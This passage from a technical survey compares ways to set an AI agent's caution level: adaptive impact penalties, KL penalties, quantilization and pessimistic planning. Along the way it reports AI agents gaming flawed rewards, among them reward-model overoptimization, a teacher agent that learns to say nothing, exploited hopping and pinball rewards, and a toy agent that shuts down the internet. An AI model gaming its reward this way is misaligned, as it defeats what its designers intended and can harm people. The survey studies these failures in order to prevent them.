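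Suppose the agent in the example above can only choose between the default and the bolder action, and the bolder action always causes a loss of 1. If λ starts at 0, the update produces this sequence:

| Steps | λ | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | rises from 0 to 0.72 | harmful action |
| 10–16 | falls from 0.81 to 0.75 | default |
| 17 | 0.74 | harmful action |
| 18–26 | falls from 0.83 to 0.75 | default |
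| 27 | 0.74 | harmful action |

From then on, the agent does harm at every tenth step. This matches the target rate, but a constant λ of 0.75 would have prevented all harm.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) studied swings like these in prediction in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. There, a similar update adjusts the range of outcomes each forecast covers. Holding the long-run error rate very close to its target makes the error rate at any given moment oscillate, even when the data are steady. They proved that this oscillation is avoidable if the average may differ from the target by about 1/√T over T steps (1% over 10,000 steps), but not if the limit shrinks faster than that. An update with a constant η keeps the average much closer to the target in the long run, so it causes the oscillation.

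### The bound on average loss

Overman and Bayati make four main assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The default is always available and never causes a loss.
- Every other action has a penalty above zero.
- The system observes each loss exactly and immediately.

Under these assumptions, a large enough λ always makes the agent choose the default. An action a beats the default only if its gain in utility exceeds λΔ(a), which means that

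$$\lambda < \frac{U(a) - U(a_0)}{\Delta(a)}.$$

These ratios are finite and there are finitely many of them, so they have a largest value, λ̄. If no action has more utility than the default, λ̄ is zero. Once λ reaches λ̄, the agent takes the default in every state and the loss is zero.

This also limits how high λ can go. At or above λ̄ it can't rise, and no single update adds more than η, so it never exceeds λ̄ + η unless it starts higher. Over T steps, the total change in λ is η times the total loss minus η times αT. Rearranging gives

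$$\text{average loss} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta T} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_{\text{start}})/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

In the two-action example, λ̄ is 0.75, so the bound after 100 steps is 10% + 8.5% = 18.5%. The agent does harm in 18 of the first 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the bound is about 10.1%. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, because the proof requires no assumptions about how they arise.

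Less accurate evaluators require a higher λ. If no action gains more than B in utility over the default, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, then λ = B/κ is enough to prevent harm. If the evaluators' errors add up to at most σ, each penalty can be wrong by as much as 2σ, and the required weight rises to B/(κ − 2σ). With B = 6 and κ = 8, the required λ is 0.75 without errors and 1.5 when σ = 2. When σ = 4, the denominator is zero, so no value of λ is guaranteed to prevent harm.

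A capable agent might find a harmful action that every evaluator scores the same as the default. The penalty for that action would be zero, so no value of λ could prevent it. λ would rise each time the action did harm, which would rule out more of the agent's other options but leave the harmful one available.

### A gridworld with seasons

Overman and Bayati compared their method with fixed-weight AUP in a world where the danger varies over time. An agent crosses a 10 × 12 grid toward a goal, and eight species live in the cells. The animals multiply in summer and become sparse in winter, over a cycle of 50 steps. The agent can't observe the temperature. Entering a cell harms every animal in it, and the default action is to stay put. The loss is 1 if a step harms any animal and 0 otherwise.

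The fixed agent used λ = 0.2 and the adjusting agent had a target of 22.5%. The table covers 70 steps in each season, with both agents starting from the same situation.

| Season | Agent | Harm | Longest wait (steps) | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed λ | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | Adjusting λ | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed λ | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter | Adjusting λ | 55 | 12 | 36 |

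In summer, the adjusting agent did less harm and had shorter waits than the fixed agent, but visited fewer cells. In winter, it visited almost twice as many cells and did nearly three times as much harm. Overman and Bayati defend this as the correct tradeoff, partly because there are fewer animals per cell in winter. But the harm figures are already based on the number of animals, and over the two seasons together the adjusting agent did slightly more harm than the fixed agent (116 compared with 107).

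The longer runs, which lasted 1,000 steps with five runs per setting, are better evidence for the method. At nearly equal violation rates (22.9% for the adjusting agent and 22.5% for the fixed one), the adjusting agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed agent earned 62. The adjusting agent's violation rate also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1% compared with 1.3% for the fixed agent. A designer who wants a particular violation rate can therefore get it reliably without first testing many weights.

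### Two text games

MACHIAVELLI is a collection of text adventure games in which players face tradeoffs between achieving their goals and behaving ethically. Overman and Bayati had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play two of them, choosing from about five actions at each step. Five evaluators, all using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust.

The games have no action for doing nothing, so the default was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so it was zero when every option was equally bad. Each agent played 10 runs of 100 steps per game, with η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0.

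| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were near or below the targets. Overman and Bayati attribute the slight excess at the 5% target in *Hero of Kendrickstone* to the short runs, since the second term of the bound is still large after 100 steps. The highest λ in a run averaged 0.82 at that target and 0.49 at the 15% target, so the update set a different weight for each target without manual tuning.

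The loss of reward depended on the game. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 15% target removed about two fifths of the violations with no clear loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target removed three fifths of the violations but reduced the reward by about a fifth.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labeled the violations, so the true rates depend on its judgment. In a separate experiment with a deliberately misaligned coding agent, the rate of harmful code also stayed close to the targets.

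### Severe harm and rare kinds of harm

If the loss is always 0 or 1, λ rises by the same amount after a near miss as after a disaster. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this severity-blindness in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*. Their controllers keep a safety margin against prediction errors. When such an error coincides with an unsafe state, they set the loss to 1 + βc, where c is the severity of the violation on a scale from 0 to 1, so the margin widens more after worse violations. They prove that, in the long run, at most a share α of steps are unsafe and the average severity is at most α/β.

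In a test on a version of the MountainCar problem with a 10% target, weighting by severity cut unsafe steps from 6.0% to 1.5% and average severity by about four fifths, but slightly reduced task performance. The ordinary update with a stricter target of 1% did better on all three measures, with only 0.9% of steps unsafe.

A severity-weighted guarantee still limits only the average loss. With α = 0.1 and β = 4, the worst possible outcome has a loss of 5, and 49 steps with zero loss are enough to bring the average down to α.

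An average can also hide frequent failures in a rare but dangerous kind of action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied the values that language-model agents enter when they use software tools, such as the account receiving a payment. If one kind of value makes up a share p of the total, limiting the overall violation rate to α still allows a rate of up to α/p for that kind. Values that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of the total, so an overall limit of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of them. In one test with a 10% limit, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but every attacked value of this kind got through.

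Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of value in advance, using labeled examples. With n examples, the lowest rate they can certify is 1/(n + 1), so certifying a rate of one in a million would take about a million examples. Designers have fewer examples of catastrophes than of any other kind of harm. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on safety certificates for tool-using agents, a system that aims for a lower rate than its examples support blocks everything.

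### The first catastrophe

In the spam filter example, the safe range runs from about 0.056 to 0.5. Suppose λ starts at 1, with η = 0.1 and a target of 10%. Each clean step lowers λ by 0.01.

| Steps | λ | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–51 | falls from 1 to 0.50 | nothing |
| 52–95 | falls from 0.49 to 0.06 | useful filter |
| 96 | 0.05 | internet shutdown |

The system then raises λ to 0.14, which is back in the safe range, but the internet is already down. The average loss is 1/96, or about 1%, so the guarantee holds throughout.

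Armstrong and Levinstein's search would have stopped at step 52, when the agent began to filter spam. The update has no stopping point and keeps lowering λ because nothing has gone wrong. A stricter target only delays the shutdown, which happens after about 9,400 steps with a target of 0.1%. With a target of zero, λ never falls, so an agent that starts out idle stays idle. If λ starts too low, the system can detect this only through violations.

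A long safe period can also weaken later protection. The update allows λ to fall below zero, which rewards the agent for departing from the default. After 1,000 steps without a violation, starting from λ = 0, λ would be −10, and it would take 112 violations in a row to make it positive again. Overman and Bayati prevent this in one of their experiments by never letting λ fall below zero. A minimum of 0.1 would also prevent the internet shutdown, but the designer would have to know where the safe range ends.

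Overman and Bayati concede that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and say it should complement monitoring of individual actions. But rarity is only part of the problem, because the shutdown in this example is certain to happen once λ falls below 0.056.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, its average risk looks low, but its chance of completing 10,000 steps without one is about 0.005%. They therefore judge an agent by its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step.

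Their agent can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the agent can ask only when a situation is unfamiliar. Over time, its total risk approaches the mentor's and the share of steps at which it asks falls to zero. This agent never has to observe a loss, whereas the update for λ can detect a dangerous setting only by observing one.

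### Harm that nobody observes

If nobody reports a violation, the system treats the step as clean and lowers λ. Overman and Bayati extend their bound to late and noisy reports. A delay of up to D steps adds at most D/T to the bound, and random errors that average to zero add a term proportional to 1/√T. The effect of a consistent bias doesn't shrink as T grows. For example, if the target is 10% and a judge misses half of all violations, the true rate can settle at 20%.

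*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) examines a similar update for predictions whose outcomes are only sometimes observed. Errors in the unobserved cases don't appear in the data, so the guarantee requires an extra assumption about how those cases relate to the observed ones. An overseer of a powerful agent would need a similar assumption about harms that are hard to see. Slow harms are a particular problem because λ may fall for a long time before the damage appears.

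### Calibrating caution before the agent acts

Other recent methods set the level of caution before deployment, so the agent doesn't have to do harm first. Overman and Bayati's earlier *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) calibrates a single threshold on existing examples to balance competing objectives in language models. *CORA* (2026) does this for agents that operate phones. A user who sets its limit to 1% can expect at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions to be harmful on average. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running total of the harm an agent has done and uses past episodes to calibrate when to stop it. Unlike the online update, all three require new cases to resemble the calibration data.

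*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy, whose risk is known to be acceptable, and a new policy that earns more reward. The method limits how many times more likely the new policy can be to take an action than the safe policy. To choose this limit, it estimates risk from records of outcomes under the safe policy, giving more weight to actions the new policy would take more often. It also adds an imaginary worst-case example to allow for harm the records don't contain. Starting from the strictest limit, it loosens the limit until the estimated risk would exceed the target.

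In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences in a simplified molecule-design task. Without a limit, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80%. Moderate limits slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

This guarantee is also an average over all the situations the agent might face, and Prinster and colleagues note that the system may need recalibration if those situations change. But the limit applies from the new policy's first action, while the update for λ loosens the penalty until something goes wrong.

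## KL penalties, quantilization and pessimism

Like Prinster and colleagues' limit, KL penalties and quantilization keep an agent close to a policy that people already trust. A KL penalty subtracts from the agent's reward a measure of how far its policy has moved from a reference policy. A quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring actions that a trusted policy might take. A pessimistic agent instead plans for the worst of the situations it considers plausible. None of these methods requires a measure of impact, but each has a parameter that sets how cautious the agent is.

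Suppose an agent chooses among many actions, one of which is harmful. The reference policy takes the harmful action one time in 1,000. A mistake in the task reward gives that action 10 points more than any other action, and the other actions all earn the same amount as each other.

### The KL penalty

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an agent's policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is

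$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if the agent ever does something the reference policy never does. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. In the example, an agent that always takes the harmful action has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

The agent maximizes its expected task reward minus β times the divergence. Like λ, the KL weight β sets the strength of a penalty, but the penalty is on distance from the reference policy instead of impact. When developers train a language model this way, an action is usually a whole response, and the reference policy is the model before this stage of training.

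*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy step by step. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier c for that condition. It then sets the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(a) to zero, where r(a) is the task reward:

$$r(a) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + 1\right) + c = 0.$$

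Solving for π(a) gives

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}.$$

The agent multiplies each action's reference probability by the exponential of the action's reward divided by β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Increasing an action's reward by β multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7.

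In the example, the odds of the harmful action are 0.001 × e^(10/β) to 0.999.

| β | Probability of the harmful action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% |

If β is too high, the agent copies the reference policy, so it gains nothing from training. It is still as useful as the reference policy, whereas an impact-penalized agent whose penalty weight is too high does nothing. It also keeps the reference policy's faults, including taking the harmful action once in 1,000 times. If β is too low, the agent maximizes the task reward over everything the reference policy has any chance of doing.

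As the designer lowers β, the agent takes the harmful action more often, so there is some warning before that action becomes dominant. The increase is still rapid, from 13% to 96% when β falls from 2 to 1. Like λ, β depends on the scale of the reward.

### Reward overoptimization

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so continued training can eventually make responses worse even as their scores rise, a problem researchers call overoptimization.

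In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimizing against a learned reward model affects the true reward. Human judgments are expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labeled, optimized language models against those smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. The true reward rose at first and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting policy.

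With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true reward of that response peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the true reward returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

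The KL penalty helped surprisingly little. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the true reward depended on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty. A higher β had much the same effect as ending training early, although they warn that this may depend on other training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

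Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the language model directly on comparisons. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4 judging quality.

How far the policy can safely move depends on how much is known about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

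$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a cap on KL divergence. Raising K beyond about ln M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. They tested the dependence on M with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well. (For the smallest reward model, a fit to ln M without the square root was about as good.) Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles ln M, so 500 times as much data justifies only about twice the KL budget.

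Developers differ on whether to use a KL term at all. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), described all cutting-edge language models as KL-regularized to a purely predictive model. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, dropped the term. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues still called a preset limit on divergence the consensus recipe. A recipe with no KL term may still restrain the policy in other ways. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their experiments, and note that their training algorithm limited how much the policy changed in each update, which also slowed its drift from the starting point.

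### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Whether any β is safe depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed ones, whose probability falls more slowly. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

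Suppose the chance that a response's proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t². One response in a million then has a reward above 1,000. An agent that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least about 10, with a divergence of 0.08 nats. If 0.001% of its responses instead have rewards above a million, it gains at least as much with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. By choosing rarer and more extreme responses, the agent can keep this gain while making the penalty negligible at any β.

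If the chance were e^(−t) instead, each of these two policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats. The extreme responses would be so rare in the reference policy that the agent couldn't favor them without a large divergence.

If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the reference policy has almost the same true quality, so the agent's enormous proxy reward brings no real benefit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β falls toward zero.

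They examined two open reward models, which seemed to be light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scored unusually highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would create a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.02.

These results don't show that current training works because of the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on true quality, which violates an assumption of the encouraging theorem. In the heavy-tailed case, training might also find a high-scoring policy other than the ones in their proof. Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case, much as it answered Hobson's objection to Turner's theorem.

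### Imitations of a trusted policy

The reference policy often only imitates the people the designer trusts. Suppose a person would never take a harmful action, but the reference policy is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of 0.1%. An agent that copies the reference policy exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the person.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this uncertainty is especially dangerous in new situations. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the person and favors those that a short program can describe. One such hypothesis is that the person will behave normally until an unprecedented event, and then maximize the task reward. The training data can't count against this hypothesis, because the event isn't in the data.

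The imitator must therefore keep assigning the hypothesis some probability. Once the event happens, the agent can switch to nearly reward-maximizing behavior with a KL divergence that depends mainly on the length of the program describing the event and the reward. The switch adds to the divergence only once, however long the agent then continues. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

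The researchers tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and served as the reference policy. The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty but could not find a useful setting. Either the agent ignored the penalty once it discovered a high-reward strategy, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. They then switched to a fixed KL budget for each conversation, which they raised gradually during training.

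With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. But 10 nats still lets a policy always do something that has a probability of only about 1 in 22,000 under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student.

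GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty messages as shorter ones, although their divergence per token was lower. The designer should therefore limit the total divergence, because behavior can change permanently even when the average divergence per token is low.

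### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization as an alternative to maximizing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. The designer supplies a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by task reward, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution (the top 10% for a 0.1-quantilizer), and picks at random from what remains.

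Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the formula. If D(a) is the trusted probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability is

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{above the cutoff,}\\ 0 & \text{below it.}\end{cases}$$

An action exactly at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

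Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know which actions are costly. Taylor also shows that quantilization is the best of the strategies that limit the cost in this way.

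In the example, the harmful action has the highest task reward, so it is always in the top fraction.

| q | Probability of the harmful action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100% |

At q = 1, the agent copies the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it maximizes the task reward over everything the distribution allows. The protection against this harmful action is already gone at q = 0.001. The size of the mistake in the reward makes no difference, so the table would be the same if the harmful action earned 10,000 extra points.

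A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A KL budget of 4.6 nats is much less strict than the quantilizer, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratios, whereas quantilization caps the ratio for each action. An agent could stay within the KL budget while taking the harmful action 75% of the time.

A KL penalty also gives the designer a guaranteed cap of this kind, but only if they know that all rewards lie within a range of width W. Z is at least e^(r/β), where r is the lowest reward, so no action becomes more than e^(W/β) times as likely. With W = 10, a hundredfold cap requires β = 10/ln 100, or about 2.2, and the agent then takes the harmful action 9% of the time.

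### When quantilization works

The cost bound fails if hidden effects can be very good as well as very bad. Suppose a person takes one action 1% of the time, with a hidden cost of 100, and a second action 1% of the time, with a hidden benefit of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, so the person seems safe to imitate. But if the costly action has the highest task reward, a 0.01-quantilizer always takes it.

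Carey proves that quantilization gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit. If only the hidden harms are limited, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than quantilization. If neither is limited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

MIRI acknowledges that repeated decisions are another weakness. One reason is that the bound grows with each separate decision. If an agent quantilizes each of 10 decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing once over complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but then the designer needs a trusted distribution over plans.

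MIRI also addresses the worry that an agent looking for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. A quantilizer would rarely do this, as long as building a maximizer is unlikely under the trusted distribution.

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed rewards, using human demonstrations. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forward, but its reward measured how far it leaned. In another, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

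Agents that maximized the task reward exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better at hopping than agents that simply imitated the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. Carey points out that even this guarantee didn't strictly apply, because the agents learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal quantilizer.

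### Planning for the worst plausible world

A pessimistic agent is cautious about its own understanding of the world. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that considers many world models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. The agent ranks these models by how probable they are given its experience, and takes them from the top until they cover more than a share ρ of the total probability. It then follows the policy

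$$\pi^\rho = \arg\max_\pi\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\rho} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where 𝓜_ρ is the set of models it kept, and V is the future reward it would expect if model ν were true. (Cohen and Hutter call this share β, but it is unrelated to the KL weight.)

Suppose the agent in the example gives 98% probability to a model in which the harmful action earns the most reward, and 2% to one in which it earns less than any other action. At ρ = 95%, the agent considers only the first model and always takes the harmful action. At ρ = 99%, it considers both models and never takes that action. This choice does not depend on the action's probability under a reference policy.

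Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can ask a mentor to choose for it. At each step, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's actual policy, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and its chance of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do more than imitate, as in an example where the mentor picks heads or tails with equal probability, although heads earns twice as much. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time at any level of pessimism.

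Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. For each event, such as a particular kind of disaster, the agent considers a model that matches the true one until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, both models make the same predictions, so experience can't favor one over the other. As long as ρ is high enough to keep the gloomier model in the set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or defers. The chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

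$$\frac{1-\rho}{w_E},$$

where w_E is the initial probability of the gloomier model.

The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even recognize it, and the result holds even if the event would earn a high task reward. But ρ may have to be extremely high. If w_E is 0.0001, keeping the risk below 1% requires ρ to be at least 99.9999%, and the bound is useless at ρ = 99%.

As ρ approaches 100%, every action goes badly in some plausible model, so the agent relies on its mentor more often. A low ρ leaves only the most probable model, so the agent acts like an ordinary maximizer. A highly pessimistic agent also can't distinguish an unprecedented disaster from an unprecedented success. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people on many tasks, but their argument is informal, and the full method would require too much computation for a powerful agent.

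### Pessimism in practical training

Practical methods approximate pessimism by lowering the agent's estimates where it has little data. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on fixed records of related tasks and in a learned simulation, and tested whether they could adapt to new tasks. To keep the agents from exploiting the simulation's errors, a penalty with an adjustable weight lowered the estimated value of actions that the records didn't support.

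The effect of the weight depended on the task. In two tasks where a simulated cheetah had to run at a target speed, a weight of 5 performed noticeably worse than 0.5 or 1. In a simple navigation task, the weight hardly mattered, so a designer who tuned it there could choose 5 and see the drop in performance only on the cheetah tasks. Removing the conservative part of training made results worse in many settings but slightly improved them on one hopping task.

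Cohen and colleagues propose handling an imitator's uncertainty by making the reference policy pessimistic. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose an imitator assigns 99.8% probability to a model in which the person never takes the harmful action, and 0.2% to one in which the person takes it half the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the two and gets 0.1%, as in the running example. The pessimistic imitator gives the action a probability of zero, so no task reward could make a KL-limited agent take it.

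If both models count as plausible, each ordinary action keeps only half its usual probability, and the imitator asks a person for help the other half of the time. It asks less often as it learns which model is right. With high probability, an agent that stays within a KL budget of this imitator also stays within the same budget of the person being imitated. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for large models.

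### Which method suits which knowledge

These methods handle ambitious tasks differently from an impact penalty. KL divergence depends on the probabilities of actions, not on their consequences. If the reference policy is an engineer who knows how to aim the laser at the asteroid, copying the engineer therefore has no KL penalty, even though it saves everyone on Earth. Chaotic weather doesn't add to the penalty either.

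The difficulty returns when the reference policy is unlikely to find the solution. If it aims at random and hits the asteroid once in a million tries, a policy that always aims correctly has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from it. A quantilizer would need q to be about one in a million, which could also multiply the hidden harm a millionfold. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the job to its mentor, because nobody has deflected an asteroid that way.

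An agent kept close to a reference policy can also copy that policy's harmful behavior. If the engineers at Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant routinely released toxic waste, an agent that stayed close to their behavior could do the same without penalty. An impact measure that counted toxic waste would penalize the release.

| Method | What the designer has to know | Too cautious | Not cautious enough |
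|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty (λ) | Which changes matter, and how much change useful work requires | does nothing | ignores its impact |
| KL penalty (β) | A good reference policy, and how large the errors in the reward can be | copies the reference policy | maximizes reward over all that the reference policy might do |
| Quantilization (q) | A trusted policy with a low average cost, and a limit on hidden benefits | copies the trusted policy | picks the top-scoring action the trusted policy might take |
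| Pessimism (ρ) | A set of models that includes the truth, and a reliable mentor | keeps asking the mentor | trusts its single best guess |

Quantilization best suits a designer who has good examples of safe behavior but can't say what makes an action harmful, provided the agent makes few decisions and a modest improvement is enough. A KL penalty is easier to use in training and allows larger improvements, so it suits a reward with a known range and a reference policy that avoids the harmful actions. Pessimism suits a designer who has no complete policy to copy but can keep a mentor available. An impact penalty is the only one of the four that needs neither a mentor nor examples of good behavior, but the designer must be able to measure change in a way that separates catastrophes from useful work.

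## Cautious settings under competitive pressure

An agent stays cautious only as long as its developer and its users leave its settings strict. Abram Demski worried that people would keep raising an agent's impact allowance to get more out of it. Competition adds to the temptation, because customers can switch to a rival whose agent has a looser setting.

Suppose a strict setting reduces the reward on every task by 2%, but prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in 10,000 tasks and do damage equal to the reward from 1,000 tasks. Without the setting, the average damage per task would be 10% of a task's reward, so the setting prevents five times as much loss as it causes. But a customer who runs 500 tasks without it has only about a 5% chance of having the accident. The other 95% of customers see only that a rival's less cautious agent performs slightly better. If some of the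 damage falls on other people, even a customer who does this calculation may choose the rival.

In the spam filter example, a rival gains nothing by lowering λ within the safe range, because the agent runs the same filter at every setting from 0.5 down to about 0.056. Performance first improves just below that range, where the agent stops all spam by shutting down the internet. An agent with many possible plans may improve a little each time its developer lowers λ, so the developer has no obvious place to stop.

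### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than skipping precautions, since dropping all of them adds only 1 to a team's score.

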